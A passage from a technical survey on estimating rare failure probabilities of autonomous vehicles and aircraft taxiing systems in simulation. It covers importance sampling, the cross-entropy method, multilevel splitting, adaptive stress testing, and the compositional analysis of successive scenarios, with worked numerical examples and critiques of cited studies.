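Recorded traffic can supply those frequencies. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) describes how to check whether a recording matches a Scenic program. The method uses labels that give road users' positions over time, and first checks whether the program could have generated the opening scene. Suppose a fleet records a million kilometres of ordinary driving and finds 50 matches for a sudden-braking program, or one every 20,000 kilometres. If the car fails in at most 0.1% of simulated runs of that program, this suggests at most one such failure every 20 million kilometres. A proper bound would also account for the uncertainty in the count of 50. The calculation assumes that the details the program generates have the same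 distribution as those in the recordings, since a match shows only that the program could have produced a situation, not how likely it was to do so.

Replaying recordings is less useful for testing a new car, because the recorded road users don't react to it. If the new car brakes earlier than the recorded one did, the car behind still follows its old path and may hit it. Learned simulators address this with trained models of other road users that can react. Starting from a recorded situation, they generate random futures, so engineers can draw as many independent runs as they like and compute a bound that is valid for the simulated traffic, though not necessarily for real traffic.

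Tests of these simulators give limited assurance about rare events. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public competition, a simulator generates 32 possible futures for each recorded scene. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains that the score depends on how probable the real future is, as estimated from those 32. A dangerous manoeuvre with a true probability of one in a thousand has only a 3% chance of appearing among them, so never producing it will barely lower a simulator's score. Another problem arises when the car under test behaves differently from the human drivers in the training data. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that models trained to imitate drivers may reproduce recorded traffic well but respond implausibly when someone intervenes in it.

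Language models can now turn crash reports, a natural source of dangerous situations, into scenario programs. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses GPT-4o mini to convert a report's text and diagram into a scenario in an extended version of Scenic. A single report can yield thousands of variations in weather, timing and behaviour. An earlier system, ScenicNL, also translated police reports into Scenic and used compiler error messages to correct the code.

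The resulting programs contain distributions, so engineers can estimate how often a car fails in variations of a particular crash. But they need other data to determine how common rain or late braking is in such situations, because one report covers only one crash. Even a thousand reports of collisions at junctions would show only what can go wrong there. Estimating the probability of a collision also requires the number of cars that crossed without incident, which crash reports leave out.

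## Estimating rare failures

Even if engineers can justify every number in a scenario program, simulating random draws from it becomes impractical when failures are rare. With n independent runs and a failure probability p, the observed failure rate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value, which for small p is about

1 / √(np).

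Since np is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 of them. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or 95 years on one machine at 30 seconds per run. (The 3 million clean runs calculated earlier would show only that p is below one in a million, not how far below.)

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sorts simulation methods by whether the goal is to find any failure, find the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting estimate the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure, though its results are easy to mistake for probabilities.

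### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they really occur and gives each run a weight to correct for this. Write r(x) for the real distribution over conditions x, and q(x) for the distribution that engineers sample from instead, called the *proposal*. The weight of a run is w(x) = r(x)/q(x), and the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) F(xᵢ),

where F(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not.

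In the earlier TaxiNet calculation, the shifted distribution started 79% of runs near the intersection instead of 10%. Each of those runs therefore has a weight of 0.10/0.79 = 0.127, and each of the others has a weight of 0.90/0.21 = 4.29. The weighted failure rate is 0.79 × 0.9 × 0.127 + 0.21 × 0.1 × 4.29 = 18%, which matches the rate under the original distribution.

The gain is much larger for rare failures. Suppose the car in front brakes at x m/s², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, and the car under test crashes whenever x exceeds 8. The failure probability is 0.0000317, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million runs for a 10% error. Now draw x from a normal distribution with mean 8. Half the runs crash, and the weight is

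w(x) = e^(−4(x − 6)).

A crash at x = 8 counts as 0.000335 of a run, and one at x = 9 as 0.000006, because such hard braking is far rarer in reality than in these simulations. About 450 runs are enough for a 10% error, 7,000 times fewer than before.

But suppose the car also crashes when x is below 1, because its network treats such gentle slowing as noise until it is too late. These crashes have a probability of 0.00135, raising the total to 0.00138. A million runs drawn from the proposal centred on 8 would have only about one chance in 800,000 of including an x below 1. The estimate therefore stays near 0.00003, which is 44 times too low, and its measured error is still 10%.

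The formula remains correct on average because a run at x = 1 would have a weight of 485 million, but in practice that run will never be drawn. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in a general version of this example, the estimate settles on the wrong value and the measured error does not reveal the problem. Plain sampling would have exposed it quickly, since 5,000 ordinary runs would include about seven gentle-braking crashes.

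One safeguard is to draw a tenth of the runs from the original distribution, which limits every weight to at most 10. A test of 10,000 runs then has a 74% chance of including at least one gentle-braking crash. This protects against missing fairly common failures, but not those that plain sampling would also miss.

### The cross-entropy method

Engineers seldom know in advance where to centre the proposal. The ideal proposal would be the real distribution restricted to failures, but finding it would require already knowing all the failures. In the cross-entropy method, engineers choose a family of distributions, such as normal distributions, and the algorithm moves step by step towards the member closest to this ideal. Early rounds may contain no failures, so the algorithm first fits the proposal to the most dangerous runs sampled, typically the worst 1% to 20%.

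In the example with hard braking only, using the worst 10%, it works like this:

1. Draw from the real distribution, with mean 4. The hardest tenth of the braking values lie above 5.3 and average 5.8, which becomes the new mean.
2. Draw around 5.8. The hardest tenth now lie above 7.0, and their weighted average is 7.3. The weights are necessary because this sample already contains too much hard braking.
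3. Draw around 7.3. About a quarter of the runs now crash, so the method uses the crashes themselves. Their weighted average is 8.2.

A final set of runs, drawn around 8.2, gives the estimate.

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied this method to lane changes. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied it to a complete driving system, with 1.3 million runs under plain sampling as a baseline. Under the learned proposal distribution, other vehicles boxed in the car under test and those behind it drove 20% faster, so dangerous scenarios occurred up to 18 times as often as under plain sampling.

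The weakness is the choice of distribution family. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can centre on hard braking or gentle braking, but not both. It could spread out to cover both, but that would waste most of the runs on values in between.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, which dates from 1951, needs no proposal. It divides the path to failure into levels of increasing danger and estimates the probability of getting from each level to the next. The failure probability is the product

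p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level).

Suppose the levels for a car in traffic are based on the smallest gap to another vehicle during the run. Engineers start with 1,000 random runs, discard those that never reach the first level, and copy the rest until there are 1,000 again. They simulate each copy from the moment it reached the level, with new random events, so it can end differently. They then repeat this for the next level.

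| Smallest gap during the run | Runs out of 1,000 that reach it | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| under 10 m | 100 | 0.1 |
| under 5 m | 80 | 0.008 |
| under 2 m | 50 | 0.0004 |
| collision | 25 | 0.00001 |

These 4,000 runs give an estimated collision probability of one in 100,000. The same number of plain runs would have only a 4% chance of containing a single collision. If the runs at each level were independent, the relative error would be about 28%, which plain sampling would need 1.3 million runs to match. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run are identical up to the point where they were copied.

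*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) restarts runs in this way and combines the method with a model of perception errors. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) uses another version, which makes small random changes to the conditions of the surviving runs. Both can set the levels as they go, for example by always keeping the most dangerous tenth of the runs. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that industry already uses such techniques and named scenarios with many variables as the main obstacle.

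### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing trains a second program, the adversary, to make the system fail. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, such as an error in the measured position of another car. It receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as its reward, and a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the total reward is highest for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

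*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) tested a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and found several categories of near mid-air collision. The researchers reported these to the developers, and the results contributed to the system's certification case.

The probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the single most likely failure. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian in each of ten frames independently with probability 0.1, and the car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses at least three times. The most likely failures are runs with exactly three misses, each with probability 0.1³ × 0.9⁷ = 0.05%. But there are 120 such runs, and others with more misses, so the failure probability is 7%, nearly 150 times higher.

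The share of runs in which an adversary causes a failure isn't the system's failure probability. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in a simulation where another vehicle cuts in ahead. They added random errors to the other vehicle's perceived position. In 2,000 runs without an adversary, the truck never crashed. After 1,000 training runs, the stress-testing adversary caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 further runs. In preliminary tests, raising the adversary's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut its success rate from 96% to 3% for the same truck.

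Warner and colleagues also trained a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, to produce dangerous sequences of errors. It caused crashes in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied than the adversary's crashes, which mostly followed one pattern. The errors involved were also much more probable. In four of the diffusion model's nine crashes, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

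In this experiment, only the plain runs can be used to calculate a failure probability. With 95% confidence, the truck crashes in at most 0.15% of cut-ins under the assumed errors, which are the worst that a sensor specification would allow and were not measured from a real sensor.

### Comparisons with plain sampling

An accelerated estimate is most convincing when a very large plain sample confirms it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) makes this comparison for four simulated systems, using 10 million plain runs of each as the reference. Its proposal distribution is a small neural network that chooses each disturbance based on the current state, so it can push a pendulum further in the direction it is already leaning.

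The weight of a run is then the product of one ratio per time step, which can become unstable. If every ratio is 5% too high, the weight after 200 steps is about 17,000 times too high. Delecki and colleagues keep training stable partly by replacing the sharp boundary between safe and failed runs with a gradual one, so that near misses also contribute to training. The final estimate still counts only real failures.

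They repeated each method ten times with 50,000 runs. The table shows the average error and its spread:

| System | Reference probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum kept upright | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
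| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 39% ± 88 | 63% ± 175 | 6% ± 10 |

Plain sampling would need roughly 12 to 280 times as many runs to match the spread in the last column, based on the formula 1/√(np). The reference values are uncertain by about 4% to 7%, which may explain the remaining average errors.

On the pendulum problem, the cross-entropy method missed a failure region. The pendulum can fall to either side, but the method learned to push it to only one. Its estimates were less than half the true value and varied very little, so repeating the procedure ten times would have made someone more confident in the wrong answer.

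In a larger test at the University of Michigan, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated about 3,500 laps of a test site with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*). Part I explains that, at each moment, the simulation identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. For example, if a driver would cut in with probability 1 in 10,000 and the simulation raises this to 1 in 10, a cut-in multiplies the weight of the run by 0.001. The idea comes from *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021).

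The estimated crash rate was 3.01 × 10⁻³ per mile, or one crash every 330 miles. This is about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. In an earlier test of the same software, *TeraSim* (2025) reported 4.16 × 10⁻³ per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio fell mostly because the human baseline rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

Liu and colleagues checked the traffic model by comparing its crash rate for human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the 3.00 in Michigan's records. The rates are close partly because they had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to fit crash statistics. Autoware crashed so often that plain simulation could have measured its crash rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles. The same precision would take 33 million miles for a system as safe as a human driver, and the Autoware result does not show how accurate the method would be for such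 a system.

Neither the simulated systems in these two studies nor the simulated truck had to interpret camera images. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users, and the other simulations modeled perception as either perfect or subject to simple random errors.

Some methods can now estimate the probabilities of much rarer events when the randomness comes from the learned component itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a model's own weights to create the proposal distribution. The paper evaluates this method on more than 300 kinds of event, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using independently obtained reference probabilities.

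### Failures without near misses

Cross-entropy and splitting both assume that the most dangerous runs so far lead towards the failures. A perception network can break this assumption, because a small change in the image can change its output abruptly. TaxiNet's failures on clear afternoons came from the aircraft's own shadow, and increasingly dangerous runs in dim light would not have led a search to them.

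Suppose that in the traffic example, one run in 10,000 has lighting in which the network never detects the car ahead, so the run always ends in a crash. The true failure probability is now 0.00011. Lighting stays the same throughout a run, so every copy has the same lighting as the original. In about 90% of attempts, none of the first 1,000 runs has this lighting, and splitting returns 0.00001 as before, which is 11 times too low. In most of the other attempts, one run has it, its copies survive every level, and the estimate is near 0.001, about nine times too high. The estimates average out to the true probability, but almost none of them is close to it. If engineers repeated the method three times, there would be a 74% chance that all three attempts missed the problem.

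Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe a related problem in the version of splitting that makes small changes to surviving runs. When a system can fail in several separate ways, the runs can become trapped near one of them. They address this by keeping survivors in several directions at each level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) instead uses a mixture of proposals with several peaks, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵. Both methods help once the initial runs contain some trace of each way to fail, but in the example with the unusual light, those runs usually would not.

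For learned components, Corso and colleagues also describe guiding the search with failures found in earlier, less well-trained versions of the network. This works if the final version fails in related ways, but retraining may create failures that no earlier version had.

Arief and colleagues seek an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of an exact estimate. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then compute the probability of that region. The bound is guaranteed only if anything more extreme than a failure is also a failure. This is plausible for braking force but may not hold for perception, because a network might miss a pedestrian at one sun angle and detect the same person at a lower one.

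Engineers can run a plain sample alongside the accelerated one. If about 30,000 plain runs produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 10,000, however many ways the system can fail. If an accelerated method gives an estimate of one in a million, which is 100 times lower than that bound, the difference depends on the assumption that its search found every important way to fail.

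## Joining results from successive scenarios

Engineers who divide a long task into stages cannot simply multiply the stages' success rates, because each stage starts wherever the last one ended.

Watson and colleagues join results from successive scenarios by computing a result for every starting state of a small model. *Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) instead simulates the scenarios in order and starts each one from the recorded end states of the one before.

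### A summary of each scenario

Watson and colleagues describe each scenario, such as 20 steps in bright light, by a *summary* (A, b). The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that an aircraft starting in state s ends the scenario in state s′ without entering the error state. The entry b(s) is the probability that it reaches the error state during the scenario. For TaxiNet, A is a 15-by-15 matrix and b is a list of 15 numbers. Both come from the Markov chain for the scenario's lighting condition, and each condition needs its own table of perception errors. For a scenario of H steps, the matrix power P^H contains A and b, where P is the chain's one-step transition matrix, including the error state.

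When one scenario follows another, their joint summary is

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂).

To get the total probability of failure, the second part adds the probability of an error in the first scenario to the probability that the aircraft gets through the first without one but has an error in the second, starting from whatever state it had reached.

Watson and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario that has two working states:

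| Starting state | Ends in s₁ | Ends in s₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| s₂ | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the scenario happens twice, a system that starts in s₁ fails with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Squaring the success rate from s₁ and subtracting the result from 1 would give 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, which is too high because some systems that pass the first scenario move to the safer state. For a system that starts in s₂, the failure probability is 0.21, but the same shortcut gives 0.19.

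The starting state may itself be uncertain. If x lists the probabilities of the starting states, the failure probability is x · b, the sum of each x(s) times b(s). Engineers who know only some limits on x can find the worst case with a linear program. Suppose that neither state in the example has a probability above 0.7. The program is then

maximise 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, subject to x₁ + x₂ = 1 and 0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 0.7.

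The maximum is 0.17, at x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3.

Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable failure probability ε to find the starting distributions that are safe enough, which are exactly those that satisfy x · b ≤ ε.

### TaxiNet in bright and dark light

TaxiNet makes different kinds of mistake, at different rates, in Boeing's bright and dark images. In bright images of a centred, straight aircraft, it gave the correct pair of bands 964 times and "centre, pointing left" 44 times. In dark images, it gave the correct pair 499 times and made that mistake 621 times.

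Watson and colleagues computed the failure probability for two successive stretches of 20 steps each. In every column below, the aircraft meets the stated starting condition with a probability of at least 90%, and the linear program chooses the worst distribution that this allows:

| Lighting | Centred and straight | Not in an outermost band | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
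| bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| pooled images | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The last row uses a single perception table for all the images. For a centred, straight start, this overstates the danger of an all-bright route by a factor of ten and understates the danger of an all-dark route by almost half.

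Nearly three quarters of the smallest figure, 3%, comes from the 10% allowance for a bad start. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight fails in 0.9% of all-bright runs, and one in the worst starting state fails in 22.1%. The linear program puts 90% of the probability on the centred, straight start and 10% on the worst state, which gives 0.9 × 0.009 + 0.1 × 0.221 = 0.030.

The same allowance helps explain why "dark, then bright" is worse than "bright, then dark". An aircraft in the worst starting state fails with probability 0.83 in a single dark stretch, so it benefits from recovering in a bright stretch first.

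Working backwards shows that seven of the 15 starting states keep the probability of failure over two bright stretches below 5%. No starting state does so for even one dark stretch, where the lowest failure probability is 26.5%.

### A racing car on different tracks

The other case study is a simplified model of an F1Tenth car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. A neural network estimates the car's position on a grid from 21 laser distance readings. Each scenario is a left turn, a right turn or a straight segment, and the car fails if it hits a wall or takes more than 30 steps to finish the segment. The controller always has access to the current segment's type.

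| Four track segments | Starts in the middle, facing forward | Starts two cells to the right |
|---|---|---|
| four left turns | 0.338 | 0.804 |
| four right turns | 0.069 | 0.213 |
| four straights | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 | 0.513 |
| right, straight, straight, right | 0.060 | 0.203 |

(As before, the starting condition holds with a probability of at least 90%.)

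A track with one left turn is more dangerous from a good start than a track with four. The car apparently comes out of the right turn in a position that makes the left turn harder, and the straights do not correct this. Multiplying success rates measured from a good start would therefore underestimate the risk. A single turn in either direction fails at most as often as four in that direction, so the product would put the failure probability of the track with one left turn at no more than 1 − 0.931 × 0.662 = 38%, while the correct figure is 51%.

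Computing all the summaries for the car took 361 seconds. After that, solving the linear programs for both case studies took less than 0.2 seconds in total. An ordinary model checker can be faster for a single short route. PRISM analysed two bright TaxiNet stretches in 7 seconds, while preparing the summaries took about 80 seconds.

### When the order is unknown

Often nobody knows how many bright and dark stretches a flight will meet, or in what order. Watson and colleagues cover this case with what they call an *acceleration rule*. It requires a condition φ on the distribution over states that has two properties for every possible scenario:

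- from any starting distribution that satisfies φ, the scenario fails with probability at most ε;
- the distribution of the survivors at the end satisfies φ again.

The failure probability after k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

The proof is that at least a fraction 1 − ε survives each scenario, and the survivors meet the condition for applying the same bound to the next one.

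In the two-state example, let φ be the condition that neither state has a probability above 0.7. The survivors' distribution is xA / (1 − x · b), where the division makes the probabilities add up to one. From the starting distribution (0.7, 0.3) it is (0.58, 0.42), and from (0.3, 0.7) it is (0.37, 0.63). Any starting distribution between these two gives a result between their results, so φ is preserved and the rule applies with ε = 0.17.

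The paper prints 0.15 here, which is wrong and would make the rule unsound. A system that starts at (0.7, 0.3) fails within five scenarios with probability 0.568. The correct figure, 0.17, gives a bound of 1 − 0.83⁵ = 0.606, but the printed figure gives 1 − 0.85⁵ = 0.556, which is below the true probability. A bound of 0.15 holds under the stricter condition that s₁ has probability at most 0.5, which the scenario also preserves. The mistake affects only this illustration, not the proof of the rule.

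Watson and colleagues pick a value of ε and take φ to be the weakest condition that keeps every scenario's failure probability at or below ε. A solver then checks whether the survivors still satisfy φ, and if they do not, the researchers try a higher ε. For bright stretches alone, ε = 0.01 works, which limits the failure probability to 4.9% after five stretches and 63% after 100.

When dark stretches are also possible, ε is 0.306, and the bound is 52% after two stretches and 84% after five. ε could not be much smaller, because even the best starting state fails in 26.5% of dark stretches, and the solver rejected the values from 0.27 to 0.30 for the dark scenario.

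The 52% is consistent with the 0.551 for two dark stretches in the earlier table because the two figures use different starting conditions. The table allows a 10% chance of the worst starting state, which raises the failure probability of the first dark stretch above 0.306 and so violates φ.

The rule is looser for some routes than for others. The table implies that roughly 30% of the aircraft that survive one dark stretch fail in the next, so the 84% bound is probably close to the true failure probability for five dark stretches. For a centred, straight aircraft that meets five bright stretches, the bound is 4.9% if the designer can rule out darkness, but still 84% if not.

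For the racing car on an unknown track, the smallest workable ε was 0.74, which gives an upper bound of 93% on the probability of failure after two segments. Without left turns, ε falls to 0.13, and the bound is 43% after four segments. For straights alone, ε is zero, so the model never fails however long the track is. Results like these are most useful for deciding where a system should not operate. Watson and colleagues describe the rule as a way to reveal trends.

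### Simulating one stage at a time

A summary requires a finite model with few enough states to analyse each one as a starting point. Yalcinkaya and colleagues avoid this requirement by simulating the whole system, including its vision software. They test two cars in the Webots simulator. The leader follows a yellow line to an intersection, where it turns left, turns right or goes straight with equal probability. The follower estimates its distance and angle to the leader from camera images and has to stay between 5 and 15 metres behind. A box in one of nine colours stands after the intersection, and the follower can mistake a black box for the leader.

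The analysis has three steps:

1. Simulate the road up to the intersection many times and save the positions and orientations of both cars at the end.
2. Simulate each of the three routes through the intersection, drawing the starting states from the saved ones.
3. Average the success rates of the three routes and multiply the result by the success rate of the approach road.

With uniformly random sampling, the results were:

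| Stage | Runs | Average simulator steps per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| approach road | 76 | 1,100 | 1.00 |
| left turn | 187 | 657 | 0.91 |
| straight on | 70 | 686 | 0.90 |
| right turn | 50 | 868 | 0.88 |
| all stages combined | 383 | 778 | 0.90 |
| whole route in one run | 639 | 1,796 | 0.88 |

The staged analysis used 3.85 times fewer simulator steps than the analysis of whole routes and took about two hours instead of six. With *Halton sampling*, which spreads the starting conditions evenly over their range, it used 4.18 times fewer steps and gave a success rate of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for whole routes.

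A second case study adds an obstacle before the approach road, either a wall across half the road or three oil barrels. The staged analysis gave a success rate of 0.73 with random sampling and 0.66 with Halton sampling. Analysing whole routes gave 0.69 and 0.61, but those analyses reached their limit of 100 runs before meeting the stopping rule, so there is no comparable speed-up figure. The stage results show that, with random sampling, the wall was harder to pass safely than the barrels. The cars kept a safe distance in 63% of runs with the wall and 94% of runs with the barrels.

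Yalcinkaya and colleagues also used the stages to search for failures, which took about half as many simulator steps as searching whole routes. This use is easier to justify than the probability estimates, because a failing run in a later stage starts from a state that an earlier run reached, so joining the two runs gives a complete example of a failure.

A short follow-up, *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024), summarises the gain as about four times fewer steps, with an estimate that differs by about 2% from the one for whole routes.

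### Problems with the statistical guarantee

Yalcinkaya and colleagues state a theorem that analyzing the scenario in stages gives the same result as applying the underlying statistical method to the whole scenario, up to the same statistical error in each stage. Their experiments do not meet the conditions for such a guarantee.

The problem starts with the stopping rule. For each stage, the software computes the standard error of the mean end state, σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the end states and n is the number of runs. It stops when the standard error hardly changes from one run to the next. This change is about σ/(2n√n), which becomes small long before the standard error does. If σ is 2 metres for the end positions, the change falls to 0.001 metres after about 100 runs, when the standard error is still 0.2 metres.

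Neither quantity depends on how precisely the failure probability is known. The left turn received 187 runs and the right turn 50, although their success rates were almost the same. In the second case study, the approach road received only eight runs with random sampling. None failed, so the calculation uses a success rate of 1.00, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability is 31%.

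The software's stopping point also depends on the data, which is the flaw that Budde and colleagues found in several statistical model checkers. *Stopping Rules for Monte Carlo Methods* (2025) describes a 2014 study by Singham on how often such rules produce intervals that miss the true value. One remedy given there is a larger initial sample, which makes stopping too early less likely.

The staged analysis also looks faster than it is because it stopped at a lower precision. Based on the run counts in the table, the standard error of its success rate is about 0.021, compared with 0.013 for whole routes. Matching the precision of whole routes would take about 2.6 times as many staged runs, which reduces the speedup from 3.85 times to about 1.5 times. Even 1.5 is optimistic, because the 187 left-turn runs started from at most 76 different states and so were not fully independent.

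The usual standard error does not apply to Halton sampling, because the points follow a fixed sequence and are not independent draws. Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, explains that such sequences can be far more accurate than random sampling, but that the accuracy of a given estimate is much harder to judge. The classical error bound depends on a measure of how irregular the simulated function is, which is usually harder to compute than the answer itself. Engineers can instead repeat the analysis with several independently randomised versions of the sequence and measure how much the estimates differ. For a fixed total number of simulations, more repetitions improve the estimate of the error but make each repetition's result less accurate.

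### How errors accumulate over stages

The guarantee for a whole route is weaker than the guarantees for its individual stages. If five stages each have a 95% confidence interval, the union bound guarantees only 75% confidence that all five intervals are correct. The stages' permitted failure probabilities also add up.

Suppose a team wants to show with 95% confidence that a route of ten equally long stages fails at most 1% of the time. If the team simulates the whole route, 299 failure-free runs are enough. If it bounds each stage separately, it could aim for a failure probability of at most 0.1% per stage, with a 0.5% chance that any one bound is wrong. Each stage then needs ln(0.005) / ln(0.999) ≈ 5,296 failure-free runs. Together, these take as much simulation as 5,296 runs of the whole route, about 18 times as much as the first method.

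The team can avoid this penalty if runs of different stages are independent and start from the right distribution. It joins the first run of every stage into one artificial route, the second run of every stage into another, and so on. An artificial route succeeds with the same probability as a real one, so 299 runs per stage without a failure are enough. This takes as much simulation as 299 whole routes, so staging saves no simulation for this kind of bound on a single route, though the stages can run in parallel. Staging saves simulation when the team uses the same runs for several routes.

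Reusing an estimate compounds its error. If 16 different stages each have an independent error of 1% in their estimated success rates, the errors partly cancel and the product is off by about 4%. When the route repeats one stage 16 times and the team uses the same estimate each time, the errors add up to about 16% in the product. This affects the TaxiNet summaries too. If the true failure probability of a bright stretch were 1.5% instead of 1%, the failure probability after 50 stretches would be 53% instead of 39%.

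The right starting distribution is also hard to obtain. Suppose that 2% of runs on the approach road end with the follower badly out of position, and that the follower then always fails at the intersection. There is a 22% chance that none of 76 runs ends this way. In that case no number of intersection runs can reveal the problem, and the confidence interval for the intersection does not account for it.

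The result also depends on which end states of the first stage are used to start the second. Suppose the cars drift too far apart in 10% of first-stage runs and stay too far apart in the second stage, and nothing else goes wrong. The true success rate is 0.9. If the second stage starts only from successful runs, the estimate is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If it starts from all runs, the same failures are counted twice and the estimate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Yalcinkaya and colleagues do not say which runs they use. The choice makes no difference in their first case study, because no run failed on the approach road, but it could matter in their second, where the wall caused many early failures.

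Multilevel splitting continues only the runs that reach the next level. *Efficiently Answering Durability Prediction Queries* (2021) proves that the product of the estimated level probabilities is then correct on average, and *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) relies on an earlier proof of the same kind. This supports starting each scenario from the end states of the previous one, although single estimates can still be far off, as in the earlier example with unusual lighting.

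### Reusing the same runs for many routes

When Yalcinkaya and colleagues simulate an intersection, the results apply only to cars that arrive from the road before it. If a different road leads there, they have to simulate the intersection again. Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues remove this restriction in *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026). They simulate each kind of road separately, from a broad range of starting states, and then use importance sampling to adapt the results to a route.

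Here the real distribution is the distribution of the previous stage's end states, and the proposal is the distribution of the simulated starting states. The method estimates both by smoothing the recorded states. It fails if cars arrive in states that no simulated run started from, because there are then no runs to reweight.

It can also handle requirements that depend on earlier stages, such as "the car nearly stops at most once". A near-stop in the third stage breaks this rule if the car already nearly stopped in either of the first two. A small automaton tracks this history, and the calculation carries the automaton's state from stage to stage along with the car's. Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia had proposed this extension because their own method covers only requirements that can be checked at each moment without any history.

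Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes built from straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts, with four requirements for each route. They simulated 1,000 runs of each kind of road and compared the combined results with 1,000 runs of every complete route. Across the 28 pairs of route and requirement, the success rates differed by at most 0.116, and by more than 0.05 in eight cases. Chance alone does not easily explain eight differences of that size, since the standard error of a success rate from 1,000 complete runs is at most 0.016. The researchers attribute the largest difference to insufficient overlap between the states in which runs on one piece of road ended and the states from which the next piece was simulated.

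Differences of this size are more serious when failures are rare. On one route, the car broke the near-stop rule in 2.3% of complete runs, but the staged estimate was 4.9%. The smoothing is also guaranteed to be accurate only as the number of runs approaches infinity, so the estimates have no error bound for a finite sample.

The staged method simulated each kind of road for 15 minutes in parallel and produced, on average, 14.6 times as many runs as simulating the complete route for 15 minutes. Its estimates differed from their values at 1,000 runs by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for complete routes. When both methods had the same total computing time, the differences were 0.038 and 0.039, which fits the earlier calculation that dividing a single route saves little by itself. Because each method was compared with its own estimates at 1,000 runs, these differences measure how quickly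 the estimates settle but not whether they settle on the right value.

### Exact model checking of connected stages

The matrix multiplication in the TaxiNet study is a special case of a more general technique. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) connect Markov decision processes through numbered entrances and exits. For each pair of entrance and exit, they compute the probability of getting from the entrance to the exit and the expected reward collected on the way, which could represent time or energy. If one process follows another, multiplying their probability matrices gives the probabilities for the combined process, just as A₁A₂ does for two taxi stretches.

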